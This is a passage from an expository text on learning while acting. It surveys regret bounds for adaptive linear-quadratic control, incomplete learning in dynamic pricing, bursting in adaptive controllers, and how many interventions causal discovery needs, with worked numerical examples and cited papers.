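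They also proved that a simple method achieves the square-root rate. The planner works in blocks, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each block it re-estimates the system, then plays the certainty-equivalent action plus noise whose variance is proportional to one over the square root of the block's length. The regret is of order √(d²nT), where d is the number of inputs and n the number of state variables. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 41 per cent. Linear control is unusual in that such simple exploration works so well. In many other learning problems, adding noise to the action that looks best is much worse than more careful exploration.

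### When disturbances do the exploring

The disturbance w keeps moving the state, so even a planner that adds no noise learns how the system behaves under its current rule. In the example, it learns that a − 0.3b is 0.3. If it already knows either a or b, it can calculate the other.

The squared error after t periods is then about 1/t without any probing. The extra loss in period t is also about 1/t, so over T periods the losses add up to roughly the natural logarithm of T. If T is a million, the logarithm is about 14, while the square root is 1,000.

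Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, proved that a planner can keep expected regret from growing faster than the square of log T in two situations. In the first, the planner knows how its actions affect the system but not how the state evolves on its own. In the second, it knows how the state evolves but not how its actions affect it, and the optimal gain has full rank, which with one variable means that the gain is not zero. A planner that hardly acts cannot learn what its actions do, and Cassel and colleagues show that √T regret can then be unavoidable, even with one state variable, one input and a known a.

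### Would the hidden differences change the action?

Liu provides a more general test. The planner knows a nominal model, and the true system differs from it by unknown parameters that enter linearly into A and B, the matrix versions of a and b. Some parameter changes are invisible because they don't alter the system's behaviour under the nominal optimal rule. Controller identifiability holds if no invisible change alters the optimal gain to first order. The planner can then learn how to act without learning the whole model.

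In the one-variable example, the change from a = 0.6 and b = 1 to a = 0.3 and b = 0 is invisible, and it is harmful because the best gain falls from 0.3 to 0. Liu contrasts it with a harmless change, in which a second state variable starts as pure noise and then comes to depend on the first variable and the action, with coefficients 0.3s and s. Under u = −0.3x the two influences cancel, so the planner never learns s. It doesn't need to, because the cancellation keeps the second variable as close to zero as possible, and the optimal gain is therefore the same for every s.

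The main theorem is local. It assumes that the true parameters lie within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of the nominal model, which is a tenth of the constant for 10,000 periods and a hundredth for 100 million. Within this range, Liu proves that the smallest achievable worst-case regret falls into one of three regimes:

- It is bounded if the optimal gain does not change to first order in any direction.
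- It grows as log T if the gain does change, but only in directions that the planner can see under the nominal optimal rule.
- It grows as √T if an invisible change also alters the gain.

In the first and third regimes, a planner that always uses the nominal rule achieves the best growth rate for regret. In the third, the error in its gain is about T^(−1/4), so its regret, which scales as T times the squared error, is about √T. Learning improves the rate only in the second regime, where a certainty-equivalent planner needs no added noise. So probing never improves the growth rate at this small scale. If the range of possible models does not shrink as T grows, regret from keeping a wrong nominal gain grows in proportion to T, and probing can be worthwhile.

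Within this local setting, the logarithmic result settles Ziemann and Sandberg's question of whether, for systems with a known A, regret can be logarithmic whenever the optimal policy is informative. They called an optimal policy uninformative if it fails to reveal some parameter change that alters the optimal controller, and proved that regret then grows at least as fast as √T.

In a simulation, Liu's planner estimated only the visible part of the model over 16,384 periods. The total error in its parameters levelled off near the size of the hidden part, while the error in its gain kept falling. A planner can do without part of the model in this way only if some combination of the state variables has no influence on the next state. Otherwise A is invertible, and controller identifiability requires the optimal rule to reveal the whole model, apart from redundant parameters.

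### Noisy outputs and larger uncertainty

The exact measurements and the narrow range of models are both strong assumptions. Liu (2026) drops them in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*. The planner sees only noisy outputs, may not know the noise variances, and faces a fixed set of possible models that does not shrink as the horizon grows.

For any two models, let g be the squared difference between their optimal controllers. Using the wrong controller adds a loss of about g per period. Liu measures the information that separates the models as the sum of two terms. The first is the difference in the prediction errors the planner would see under one of the two controllers. The second is the difference in how the models respond to inputs, multiplied by g because a larger potential loss justifies more probing. As the two controllers become more alike,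 this information may vanish faster than g. In the worst case it is about g^ρ, so a larger ρ means that it vanishes faster.

A short calculation gives the growth rate of regret. After T periods the planner has about T × g^ρ of information, and it can tell the models apart once this is about 1. Models with g below T^(−1/ρ) remain indistinguishable, and confusing them causes regret of up to T × T^(−1/ρ) = T^(1 − 1/ρ). At ρ = 1 this is a constant, but the planner incurs that regret again each time the horizon doubles, so total regret grows logarithmically with T.

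| What separates models with different optimal controllers | Growth of regret | Growth term for a million periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models have the same optimal controller | Bounded | 1 |
| Information is proportional to g (ρ = 1) | log T | 14 |
| Information vanishes as g^1.5 | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| Information vanishes as g² | √T | 1,000 |
| Nothing separates some of the models | T | 1,000,000 |

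Liu illustrates the last row with a system whose planner measures one variable, but whose cost also depends on a second variable that the planner never observes. The measured variable affects the hidden one with unknown strength θ, and the best action depends on θ. Neither the action nor the hidden variable affects the measurements, so the measurements have the same distribution for every θ and probing cannot reveal it. This cannot happen if the cost depends only on the measured outputs and the planner's effort, with known positive weights on both. Regret then grows no faster than √T.

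If the set of models is specified exactly, a finite procedure can determine the growth rate of regret before the planner collects any data. A planner achieves this rate by sending a few strong pulses to find roughly which models are possible, then using a certainty-equivalent controller with added noise that shrinks over time. If an output or a planned action becomes too large, the planner restarts by sending new pulses and choosing a controller again, so it does not need to begin with one that works for every model. The restarts add at most a logarithmic term to the regret.

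### Randomising until there is enough evidence

Regret rates of this kind are averages over random noise. In *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, Rantzer (2025) instead assumes that an opponent chooses the disturbances and the unknown parameters to do the most harm. In the one-variable case, the planner knows that a is either α or −α and that b is either 1 or −1. One of the two actions αx and −αx cancels the current state, while the other pushes it twice as far as it would have gone without action.

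The planner calculates a score from past data that measures how strongly the evidence favours one model. If the score is at least 2α²x², the planner acts as if that model were true, which is certainty equivalence. Otherwise it randomises. Its action has the same average squared size as under certainty equivalence, but the average action is smaller. It equals the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by the score divided by 2α²x². With one variable, the planner can do this by choosing at random between the actions it would take if each model were true. It picks each with equal probability when the score is zero, and picks the favoured action three times out of four when the score is half the threshold. The threshold grows with x² because acting on the wrong model does more damage when the state is far from zero.

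If the state starts at zero, this policy keeps the total squared state below γ² times the total squared disturbance, where γ = α + √(1 + α²). No policy can guarantee a smaller multiple. When α = 1.1, γ² is about 6.7. At that value of α, the state would drift away from zero without control, and no fixed linear controller could stabilise the system under both signs of b.

In simulations with 10 and 100 state variables, Rantzer's controller got the system to track its target after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps, respectively. After that, the controller learned more slowly because good control left smaller errors to learn from.

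The single-input controller in *Minimax optimal dual control*, which assumes that A is known, follows the same pattern. In a simulated unstable system, it did nothing for the first three steps, when exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its action for one step and quickly learned the input's effects. Once it has enough data, it becomes a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller. Neither controller's guarantee gives a growth rate for regret.

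### Why the results do not extend to unknown causal graphs

All these learning results assume linear dynamics, so an action twice as large has twice the effect. A planner can then add a little noise to its actions and work out from the response what a large action would do. But if an effect appears only above some threshold, actions below that threshold won't reveal it.

The results also assume that the planner can recover from its errors. Simchowitz and Foster, like Cassel and colleagues, give it a controller known to keep the system stable. Cassel and colleagues' planner returns to that controller permanently if the state or the gain becomes too large. Liu's restarts make such a controller unnecessary, but they still require that some controller can stabilise each possible model.

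A causal graph raises further problems. In these models the planner knows which variables matter, and time determines the direction of every arrow, since today's state and action affect tomorrow's state. The disturbances are also independent of the planner's past states and actions, so they provide some of the variation it would otherwise need to create by experimenting. If an unmeasured confounder affected both today's state and tomorrow's, the planner's estimate of a could settle on a wrong value, and more data of the same kind would not correct it. With random noise in the action, the planner could still learn that action's effect, as randomisation made possible in the heart trial, but not necessarily how the other variables affect one another.

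The regret calculations also rely on the assumption that small errors in the model lead to small errors in the action, but a missing or reversed arrow can change the best action completely. Liu's question still applies then, since a planner can ask whether the graphs that fit its records would call for different actions, as the cardiologists' two graphs did.

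## Can a planner stay wrong for ever because it never tests?

A planner can stay wrong for ever if its choices produce only data that its mistaken beliefs predict. Economists call this incomplete learning, and it can happen even to a planner that keeps perfect records and updates its beliefs correctly.

Suppose a seller with no costs sets a price p each week. Average weekly sales are either 10 − p, if customers are sensitive to price, or 6.4 − 0.4p, if they are less sensitive. The seller gives the first, steeper line a probability of 4/9. Expected sales are then 8 − (2/3)p, and expected revenue is highest at a price of 6.

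| Price | Steep line: sales (revenue) | Flat line: sales (revenue) | Revenue the seller expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 (25) | 4.4 (22) | 23.3 |
| 6 | 4 (24) | 4 (24) | 24 |
| 8 | 2 (16) | 3.2 (25.6) | 21.3 |

The seller charges 6 and earns 24 a week on average. It could earn 25 by charging 5 if the steep line is true, or 25.6 by charging 8 if the flat line is true. Bayes' rule updates its belief by multiplying the odds on the steep line by

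P(this week's sales | steep line) / P(this week's sales | flat line).

At a price of 6, both lines predict average sales of 4. If sales vary randomly around that average in the same way on both lines, the ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 5.

If sales had no random variation, one week at a price of 5 would lower expected revenue by 0.67 and settle the question, an answer worth 1.33 in every later week. If weekly sales instead have a standard deviation of 1, a small price change of d costs (2/3)d² and improves the seller's belief enough to raise expected revenue by about 0.11d² in each later week. The seller needs about seven weeks to recover the lost revenue. A smaller change takes just as long, because the cost and the benefit are both proportional to d².

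The lines cross exactly at the seller's favourite price because a seller that has charged 6 for years knows how much it sells at 6 and little about other prices. Every line it still considers possible therefore passes through that point. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) gives the example of a price that the law has fixed for a long time. According to *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014), banks could quote each borrower a different interest rate, but they often choose to leave the rate on a consumer loan unchanged for long periods.

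### How a seller gets stuck

McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, studied a seller who faces two possible linear demand curves and values future revenue, but discounts it. Even the best policy can leave this seller permanently ignorant of which curve is the true one. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved for a much broader class of problems that, under general conditions, the planner's beliefs always settle down, though not necessarily on the truth. So the fact that a belief has stopped changing is only weak evidence that it is right.

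Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, calculated how often a seller stops learning if it always charges the price that looks best for the next customer. In their example, each customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, where p is the price, and the seller doesn't know which formula is right. Both give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller can't learn which is right from sales at that price. It chooses that price when it gives the second formula a probability of 2/3. The authors prove that this probability can approach 2/3 but never cross it.

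If the seller's belief in the flatter line starts at 1/2, it can end only at 0 or at 2/3. Under Bayes' rule the average of the possible final beliefs must equal the starting belief, so the belief ends at 2/3 in three cases out of four. The seller is certain to get stuck at 2/3 if the flatter line is true, and has an even chance of getting stuck there if the steeper one is. In simulations, the average loss after 500 customers equalled what a fully informed seller would earn from 27 customers, and it kept growing in proportion to the number of customers.

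Some sellers avoid this trap. Harrison and colleagues also tried two S-shaped demand curves that cross at a price of 0.95. As the seller's belief changes, the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping 0.95, so the seller learns something from every price it charges. But in their experiments with other families of curves, traps were typical.

Loertscher and McLennan extend the result to any finite number of possible demand curves. If a seller that ignores the future would fall into one of these traps, a seller that gives the future a small enough positive weight would too. A very patient seller generally avoids prices close to the uninformative one.

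### Forced price changes

The simplest remedy is to forbid the uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues kept their seller's price at least a fixed distance from 1, and proved that the seller's total loss then stays below a constant no matter how many customers arrive. Over 10,000 customers, raising the minimum distance from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the loss from about 40 customers' worth of profit to about 7. Over the first ten customers, the smaller distance did slightly better because the seller had no time to use what it learned.

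A seller that knows neither the height nor the slope of its demand curve needs to vary its price around those it has already charged, because there is no single price to forbid. Den Boer and Zwart (2013), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, therefore make the seller avoid an interval around its average past price, and shrink the interval as data accumulate. In Keskin and Zeevi's version, the price in period t must differ from the past average by at least a constant divided by the fourth root of t. If the constant is 1, the minimum difference is 0.5 in period 16 and 0.1 in period 10,000.

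Keskin and Zeevi prove that regret under this rule grows no faster than √T log T, and that no policy can do better than √T, the same rate as in linear control. Regret grows in proportion to T if the seller never experiments or if it devotes a fixed share of periods to test prices. If the seller already knows its average sales at one long-standing price, and that price isn't the best one, regret can grow as slowly as log T. The seller must still avoid getting stuck at the old price. In their simulation, regret grew in proportion to T when the seller never forced a price change.

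### Turn-off and bursting

Engineers met the same problem in controllers that estimate a system while running it. *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) gave an early account of one form, turn-off, in which a cautious controller's actions become very small. If b, the effect of the action, can change over time, turn-off reinforces itself, because the variance of the estimate of b grows between measurements and makes the next action even smaller.

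For example, suppose a controller wants an output of 1 from a system y = bu + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1. It estimates b at 0.3 with a variance of 0.1, and possible changes in b add 0.1 to the estimate's variance after each period. Certainty equivalence gives an action of 3.33, while the cautious action is 0.3 / (0.3² + 0.1), or 1.58. If the estimate stays at 0.3, the cautious action falls to 1.11 in the second period and 0.44 in the tenth, when the estimate's variance reaches 0.59. The action keeps shrinking towards zero. If b were constant, the variance could never rise, so this could not happen. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) accordingly recommends cautious control for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and advises against it for systems that change. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes one remedy, which is to add a term to the loss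 for the quality of the estimates, as the information bonus does.

Bursting affects controllers that have been working well. Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = 1.5x + u and the controller sets u = −kx. The best value of k is 1.5, and the system is stable for any k between 0.5 and 2.5. Good control keeps x and u so close to zero that sensor errors and minor disturbances dominate the data. The controller keeps updating its estimates from these data, and k drifts. While k is below 2.5, the drift is hard to notice because each deviation still dies away. At 2.6, each period multiplies the deviation by −1.1, and a deviation of 0.01 grows to 1 within about 50 periods. These large swings are informative, so the estimates recover and the system calms down, after which the drift can begin again.

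Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, found such bursts in several widely used estimation methods and traced them to data with too little variation. The missing property is persistent excitation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines it by the condition

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T, for every t,

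where φ lists the signals that multiply the unknown parameters, I is the identity matrix, and T and α are fixed positive numbers. Over every stretch of length T, the signals must vary by a minimum amount in every direction. For the seller, φ is (1, p). If p is always 6, the seller cannot detect an error that raises the intercept of the demand line by 6 and makes its slope steeper by 1, since predicted sales at 6 stay the same. Alternating between 5 and 7 would expose the error. The condition has to hold over every stretch because an early burst of experiments does not prevent later drift.

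According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), a controller is robust if the excitation is large enough relative to the disturbances. Otherwise, bursting can affect any system that does estimation and control at the same time.

A controller can also prevent drift without disturbing the system, by not updating parameters that the data give no information about. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that, with a suitable update rule, errors in the excited parameters shrink exponentially while errors in the unexcited ones stay as they were. The remaining errors don't affect control while the system keeps to the kinds of motion it has already made, but they may matter when the controller gets a new task.

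### Right about what happens, wrong about what would happen

The seller knew it was unsure, but a planner can also be confident in a wrong model because every prediction it has checked came true. Game theorists call this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player is right about everything that happens in the game as played but, as Loertscher and McLennan note, may be wrong about what other players would do at points the game never reaches.

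Thomas Sargent used the idea to study American inflation in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999). The government in Sargent's model thinks it can lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In fact, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and the public comes to expect whatever inflation the government aims for.

A version with invented numbers shows how the data support the mistake. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is as expected, and one point lower for each point of unexpected inflation. The government aims for 5 per cent inflation and the public expects it, but chance moves the actual figure up and down. When inflation turns out at 6 per cent, unemployment is 4 per cent, and when inflation is 4 per cent, unemployment is 6 per cent. The government concludes that

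unemployment = 10 − inflation,

which fits every observation. If it wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment, this equation makes 5 per cent inflation the best choice, with a loss of 50. The government believes that zero inflation would bring 10 per cent unemployment and a loss of 100. Once the public expected zero inflation, unemployment would really be 5 per cent and the loss 25.

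To discover its error, this government has to lower inflation for long enough that the public expects the lower rate. The small forced changes that help the seller would not help here, because secretly varying the inflation target from month to month would produce more surprises and so more evidence for the wrong equation.

### Does noise rescue the planner?

Even large random noise may not push a planner off a wrong estimate. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) simulated a planner that observes y = θx + noise, where the true θ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The planner repeatedly estimates θ and sets x to its estimate minus 1. If the estimate is 1, x is zero and the planner learns nothing more about θ. In about 20 per cent of 2,000 runs, the estimate settled at 1 within 10,000 periods and was still there after 30,000.

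More noise can make a trap harder to escape. As the weekly seller's belief approaches the trap at 4/9, its price approaches 6 and it learns more slowly. Loertscher and McLennan describe the result as a ratchet, in which halving the distance to the trap and then increasing it by half leaves three-quarters of the original distance. If the seller's sales are normally distributed with standard deviation s, each week multiplies the distance between its belief and 4/9 by roughly 1 + 0.4z/s, where z is a standard normal draw. When s is 1, typical multipliers are 0.6 and 1.4, whose product is 0.84, so the belief tends to move towards the trap. When s is below about 0.26, the jumps are large enough to drive the belief away.

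A planner that never tests can stay wrong if chance doesn't move the variable whose effect is in question. Random variation in sales does not change the price, so it doesn't reveal how price affects sales. In linear control, disturbances move the state itself, and the planner can see what follows. Even then, the wrong kind of variation can mislead the planner, as the inflation data misled the government.

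Changes in the system don't reliably free a stuck planner either. In a second set of simulations, Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back repeatedly, and about 20 per cent of runs still got stuck. They prove that a planner can escape if θ keeps moving away from the trap faster than a critical rate.

Keskin and Zeevi also show that when θ is constant, the estimate converges on the truth if the sum of x² over all periods grows without limit, and on the uninformative value if the sum stays finite. Harrison and colleagues show something similar for a Bayesian seller learning which of two demand curves is true. The seller's expected error shrinks exponentially if the curves differ by at least some fixed amount at every price it charges. This result requires that one of the two curves be the true one. The government in Sargent's model doesn't meet the equivalent condition,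 because it never considers that the public's expectations matter.

Forgetting old data can help a planner correct a wrong belief, because those data hold its estimate in place. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a planner which suitably limits how far back it looks can avoid incomplete learning without any forced experiments. Near the trap, its recent data contain so little information that the estimate jumps about and x moves away from zero. The government in Sargent's model sometimes escapes in a similar way, because it gives more weight to recent data. A run of chance shocks can make the trade-off between inflation and unemployment look weaker, so the government lowers inflation. The public's expectations follow, unemployment does not rise as the old equation predicted, and inflation soon falls close to zero. But once expectations have adjusted, the new data again contain little except surprises,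 and the government gradually returns to its old belief and to high inflation.

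## Which causal questions need an intervention, and how many experiments do they take?

The government in Sargent's model went wrong because it never considered the true model. But even a planner that considers every causal graph may be unable to choose among them from observation alone, because different graphs can imply exactly the same observational data.

Suppose a person keeps a diary of poor sleep, stress and headaches, without noting which came first. Half the days are stressful. The person sleeps badly on 80 per cent of stressful days and 20 per cent of calm ones, and has a headache on 60 per cent of stressful days and 10 per cent of calm ones. Among the stressful days alone, or the calm days alone, headaches are equally common after good and bad sleep. Three graphs fit this diary:

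- the chain: poor sleep → stress → headaches
- the reversed chain: headaches → stress → poor sleep
- the fork: poor sleep ← stress → headaches

Headaches occur on 50 per cent of days with poor sleep and 20 per cent of other days. If the chain is right, sleeping well every night would reduce headaches from 35 per cent of days to 20 per cent. If the fork or the reversed chain is right, it would make no difference.

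The diary does rule out a collider, in which poor sleep and headaches both cause stress and have no other connection. Sleep and headaches would then be unrelated across all days but related among stressful days, because a stressful day after a good night is more likely to have included a headache than one after a bad night.

The chain, the reversed chain and the fork form a Markov equivalence class, which is a set of causal graphs that imply the same independences among the variables. By the standard test, given in *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022), two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unlinked causes. More observational records never narrow the class, though stronger assumptions can. Eberhardt (2012) notes in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for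 Causal Discovery* that observation alone distinguishes these three graphs if all effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

The cardiologists' two graphs linked different pairs of variables, so they were not equivalent, and accurate records of heart damage could have told them apart.

### How one experiment orients several arrows

Randomising a variable removes the arrows that point into it and leaves the arrows that point from it to other variables. If the diarist could randomise stress, one experiment would distinguish all three graphs.

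| True graph | Does sleep depend on randomised stress? | Do headaches depend on randomised stress? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | No | Yes |
| Reversed chain | Yes | No |
| Fork | Yes | Yes |

Randomising sleep instead would separate the chain from the other two, but would not tell the fork from the reversed chain.

More generally, an experiment that randomises a group of variables reveals the direction of every link between that group and the rest. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) gives the rules the planner can then use to infer further arrows. Suppose the planner learns that A causes B, and already knows that B is linked to C but A is not. Then B must cause C, because an arrow from C to B would create a collider that the original records would have revealed. If A causes B and B causes C, any link between A and C must run from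 A to C, since otherwise the arrows would form a loop.

Eberhardt gives an example with five variables, V, W, X, Y and Z. Observation reduces the 29,281 possible graphs without loops to 12, which share the same six links but differ in their directions. If an experiment shows that Z causes Y, the directions of four more links follow, and only the link between W and X remains undetermined. Randomising Z is still a poor choice, because it can never settle the whole graph by itself. Randomising X may settle the whole graph at once, and if it doesn't, one more experiment is enough.

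### Counting the experiments

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many experiments a planner needs if it starts with no knowledge of the graph. The paper assumes no unmeasured confounders, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the data. It also assumes that each experiment reveals without error which variables depend on which, and that effects never cancel exactly, which would hide a link.

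If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal links among N variables when N is above two, and in the worst case no method can do it with fewer. Randomising A shows whether A directly causes B. If it does not, either B causes A or the two have no link. To find out which, the planner can randomise B while leaving A alone, or leave both alone and see whether they are linked. Randomising both in the same experiment reveals nothing about the link between them.

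A planner that can randomise many variables at once, each independently of the others, needs far fewer experiments. The table shows a plan for eight variables, A to H.

| Experiment | Randomised | Left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | C, D, G, H | A, B, E, F |
| 3 | B, D, F, H | A, C, E, G |
| 4 | None | All eight |

For every pair of variables, at least one of experiments 1 to 3 randomises one and leaves the other alone. But all three randomise H, so they cannot show whether anything causes H. Experiment 4 is passive observation, so H is not randomised and the effects of its causes can be seen. The plan therefore takes four experiments, whereas randomising one variable at a time takes seven. A planner that can randomise only two variables at a time needs five.

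In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, with the logarithm rounded down, and some graphs require that many. For 1,000 variables this is 10 experiments instead of 999, but each would randomise about half the variables. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that in biology some variables may be impossible to control.

The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is linked and the planner happens to randomise effects before their causes. Shanmugam and colleagues prove that on such graphs, a planner following a deterministic rule gains nothing in the worst case by adapting to earlier results. Choosing experiments partly at random helps, because no graph then leads to that bad order every time. The expected number of experiments falls to the order of log log N if each can randomise any number of variables.

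Good records also reduce the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt conjectured that a planner who knows the equivalence class needs at most log₂(C) experiments, rounded up, where C is the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another. Shanmugam and colleagues credit Hauser with a later algorithm that achieves this.

### Confirming a model or searching for one

Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya distinguish verification, which checks whether a proposed graph is right, from search, which finds the graph without a proposal. In both cases the planner already knows the equivalence class.

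Suppose 1,000 variables form a path, each linked only to its neighbours, and the records show no colliders. All the arrows must then point away from one variable, the root. Any of the 1,000 could be the root, so 1,000 graphs fit the records.

If the planner thinks that variable 400 is the root, it can randomise that variable. If both neighbours respond, the guess is right, and this determines the direction of every other arrow. If variable 399 does not respond, it must be a cause of 400, and the root lies on 399's side.

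A planner without a guess can start in the middle and halve the remaining path with each experiment. This design is adaptive, because the planner chooses each experiment after seeing the earlier results. In a fixed design, the planner chooses every experiment in advance and so has to intervene on one end of every link, which on a path means every second variable.

| Task on a path of 1,000 variables | Experiments on one variable each |
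| --- | --- |
| Confirm a correct guess | 1 |
| Search, choosing each experiment after the last | At most 9 |
| Search in two rounds | About 43 |
| Search with a fixed design | 500 |

In the two-round search, the planner tests 22 evenly spaced variables to find the right stretch, then tests every second variable in that stretch. The number of rounds matters when each round takes a long time but many experiments can run side by side. In *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, Choo and Shiragur (2023) prove that with n variables and r rounds, the worst-case number of experiments is of order r × n^(1/r) times the number needed for verification, until r reaches about log n. Beyond that, more rounds don't improve the growth rate. A planner that could randomise 500 variables at once would need only one experiment on this path.

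Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya show which arrows a planner must test to confirm any proposed causal graph. If an arrow's two ends have the same direct causes apart from each other, reversing the arrow changes no observable independence. For each such arrow that the records leave open, some experiment must randomise exactly one end. Once the planner has done this for all of them, the remaining arrows follow. On the path, only the arrows leaving the root qualify, so one experiment covers them. Having a graph to confirm reduces the number of experiments less when there are eight variables with every pair linked. Confirming that graph takes four single-variable experiments, while searching for it can take seven.

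An adaptive search needs at most on the order of log n times as many experiments as verification. A planner that already has a causal model can therefore need far fewer experiments to check it than to learn one from scratch.

This remains true of a model that is slightly wrong. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya, 2023) describes a search that starts with the experiments that would confirm the planner's model and then works outwards. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the model's error, which is roughly the number of variables the search must cover to find the mistakes. If the planner guesses that the root is variable 400 on the path and it is really 403, testing 400, 402 and 404 is enough to find it. If the root is really 900, doubling the step each time takes 17 experiments, about twice as many as ignoring the guess. In general,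 a bad model can multiply the number of experiments by a constant factor but doesn't change the order of growth.

The guarantee requires the model to belong to the right equivalence class, so its links must be correct even if its arrows are not. Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya give the example of a company that hosts many small software services and does not know which ones call which. The company may have a map from an earlier search, which it can check by deliberately causing faults in a test copy of the system. They add that it could not use their algorithm directly, because users' behaviour affects several services at once and acts as an unmeasured confounder.

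### What breaks the counts

When two variables are linked, an unmeasured common cause can exist alongside a direct effect, which makes the link hard to interpret. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, detect many of these cases by comparing P(Y | X = x) with P(Y | do(X = x)) while holding Y's other causes fixed by intervention. Any difference indicates confounding. The comparison usually adds to the number of experiments needed, because it takes one that leaves X alone and another that also sets X.

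When variables form feedback loops, the planner may not be able to learn the causal graph even by randomising every variable separately. Xu and Zhang give the example of global warming, which thaws permafrost and so releases gases that cause more warming. If the largest group of variables that all affect one another has five members, the planner needs at least five experiments in the worst case and must randomise four variables at once. Confounders raise both numbers. Xu and Zhang's method still cannot detect a confounder between two variables that directly cause each other.

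Stronger assumptions can also make each experiment more informative. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2025) shows that if effects are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden confounders, each experiment on a single variable reveals all of that variable's direct causes, even when it is part of a causal loop.

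Real interventions are often imprecise. Some weaken the influence of a variable's usual causes without removing it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that what such an experiment can distinguish depends on which variables it targets and how it changes them. Other interventions affect more than their target, as the heart drugs may have done, and a planner that overlooks this can draw a causal arrow from the wrong variable.

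The counts are also based on each experiment producing unlimited data. In the sleep example, if the chain is right, randomising sleep gives headaches on 50 per cent of days after bad nights and 20 per cent after good ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the diarist needs about 40 nights of each kind. If the true figures were 35 and 30 per cent, the diarist would need nearly 1,400 of each. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, *FOCUS* (2026) proposes a method that starts without any records and stops once there is a chosen level of confidence in both the graph and the effect strengths.

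Unequal costs can remove most of the benefit of adaptive search. For example, a hub variable might be linked to 100 others, with an experiment costing 1,000 on the hub and 1 on any other variable. If one outer variable causes the hub and the hub causes the rest, a planner that guesses the right outer variable can confirm it at a cost of 1. Without a guess, the planner must either test the hub for 1,000 or try the outer variables one by one, at a cost of up to 100. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *New metrics and search algorithms for weighted causal DAGs*, prove that in the worst case no search method can avoid a gap of order n between the cost of searching and the cost of confirming a correct guess, where n is the number of variables. A good initial model is therefore most useful when some experiments are very expensive.

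Typical graphs may be easier than these worst cases. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers planners that randomise single variables chosen at random, and allows some hidden confounding. In dense random graphs, the expected share of arrows whose direction the planner gets wrong falls in proportion to 1/N. In sparse random graphs, the share need not fall, but it varies less from graph to graph as N grows.

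### When records or another experiment will do

A planner that knows the graph but not the strength of an effect can sometimes calculate that strength from its records, without an experiment. It can do this when the effect is identifiable, meaning that every model that fits both the graph and the records implies the same strength. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, sets out three rules, known as the do-calculus, for deciding whether an effect is identifiable. Each rule uses the graph to justify a change in a formula. The planner may add or drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome, replace an intervention with an observation where no confounding remains, or add or drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

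The adjustment for heart damage in the invented heart example follows from two of these rules. The laws of probability give

P(death | do(suppress)) = Σ P(damage | do(suppress)) × P(death | do(suppress), damage).

Suppressing the beats does not change the damage, so the first factor is P(damage). Among patients with equal damage, nothing confounds the beats and death, so the planner can replace do(suppress) in the second factor with the observation that the beats are suppressed. The formula then contains no intervention, so the planner can calculate it from ordinary records.

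*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that if an effect is identifiable from observational data, some sequence of Pearl's rules will produce a formula for it. When no sequence does, the planner needs an experiment or a further assumption.

The experiment need not be on the cause itself. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, consider the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. Nobody can set a person's cholesterol directly, but researchers can randomise diet. In their graph, diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, one hidden factor affects both diet and cholesterol, and another affects both diet and heart disease. Records cannot identify the effect. Ignoring diet leaves it as a source of confounding, and comparing people on the same diet creates a new link between the hidden factors, because diet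 is a collider between them. Randomising diet cuts both hidden factors off from it, and then

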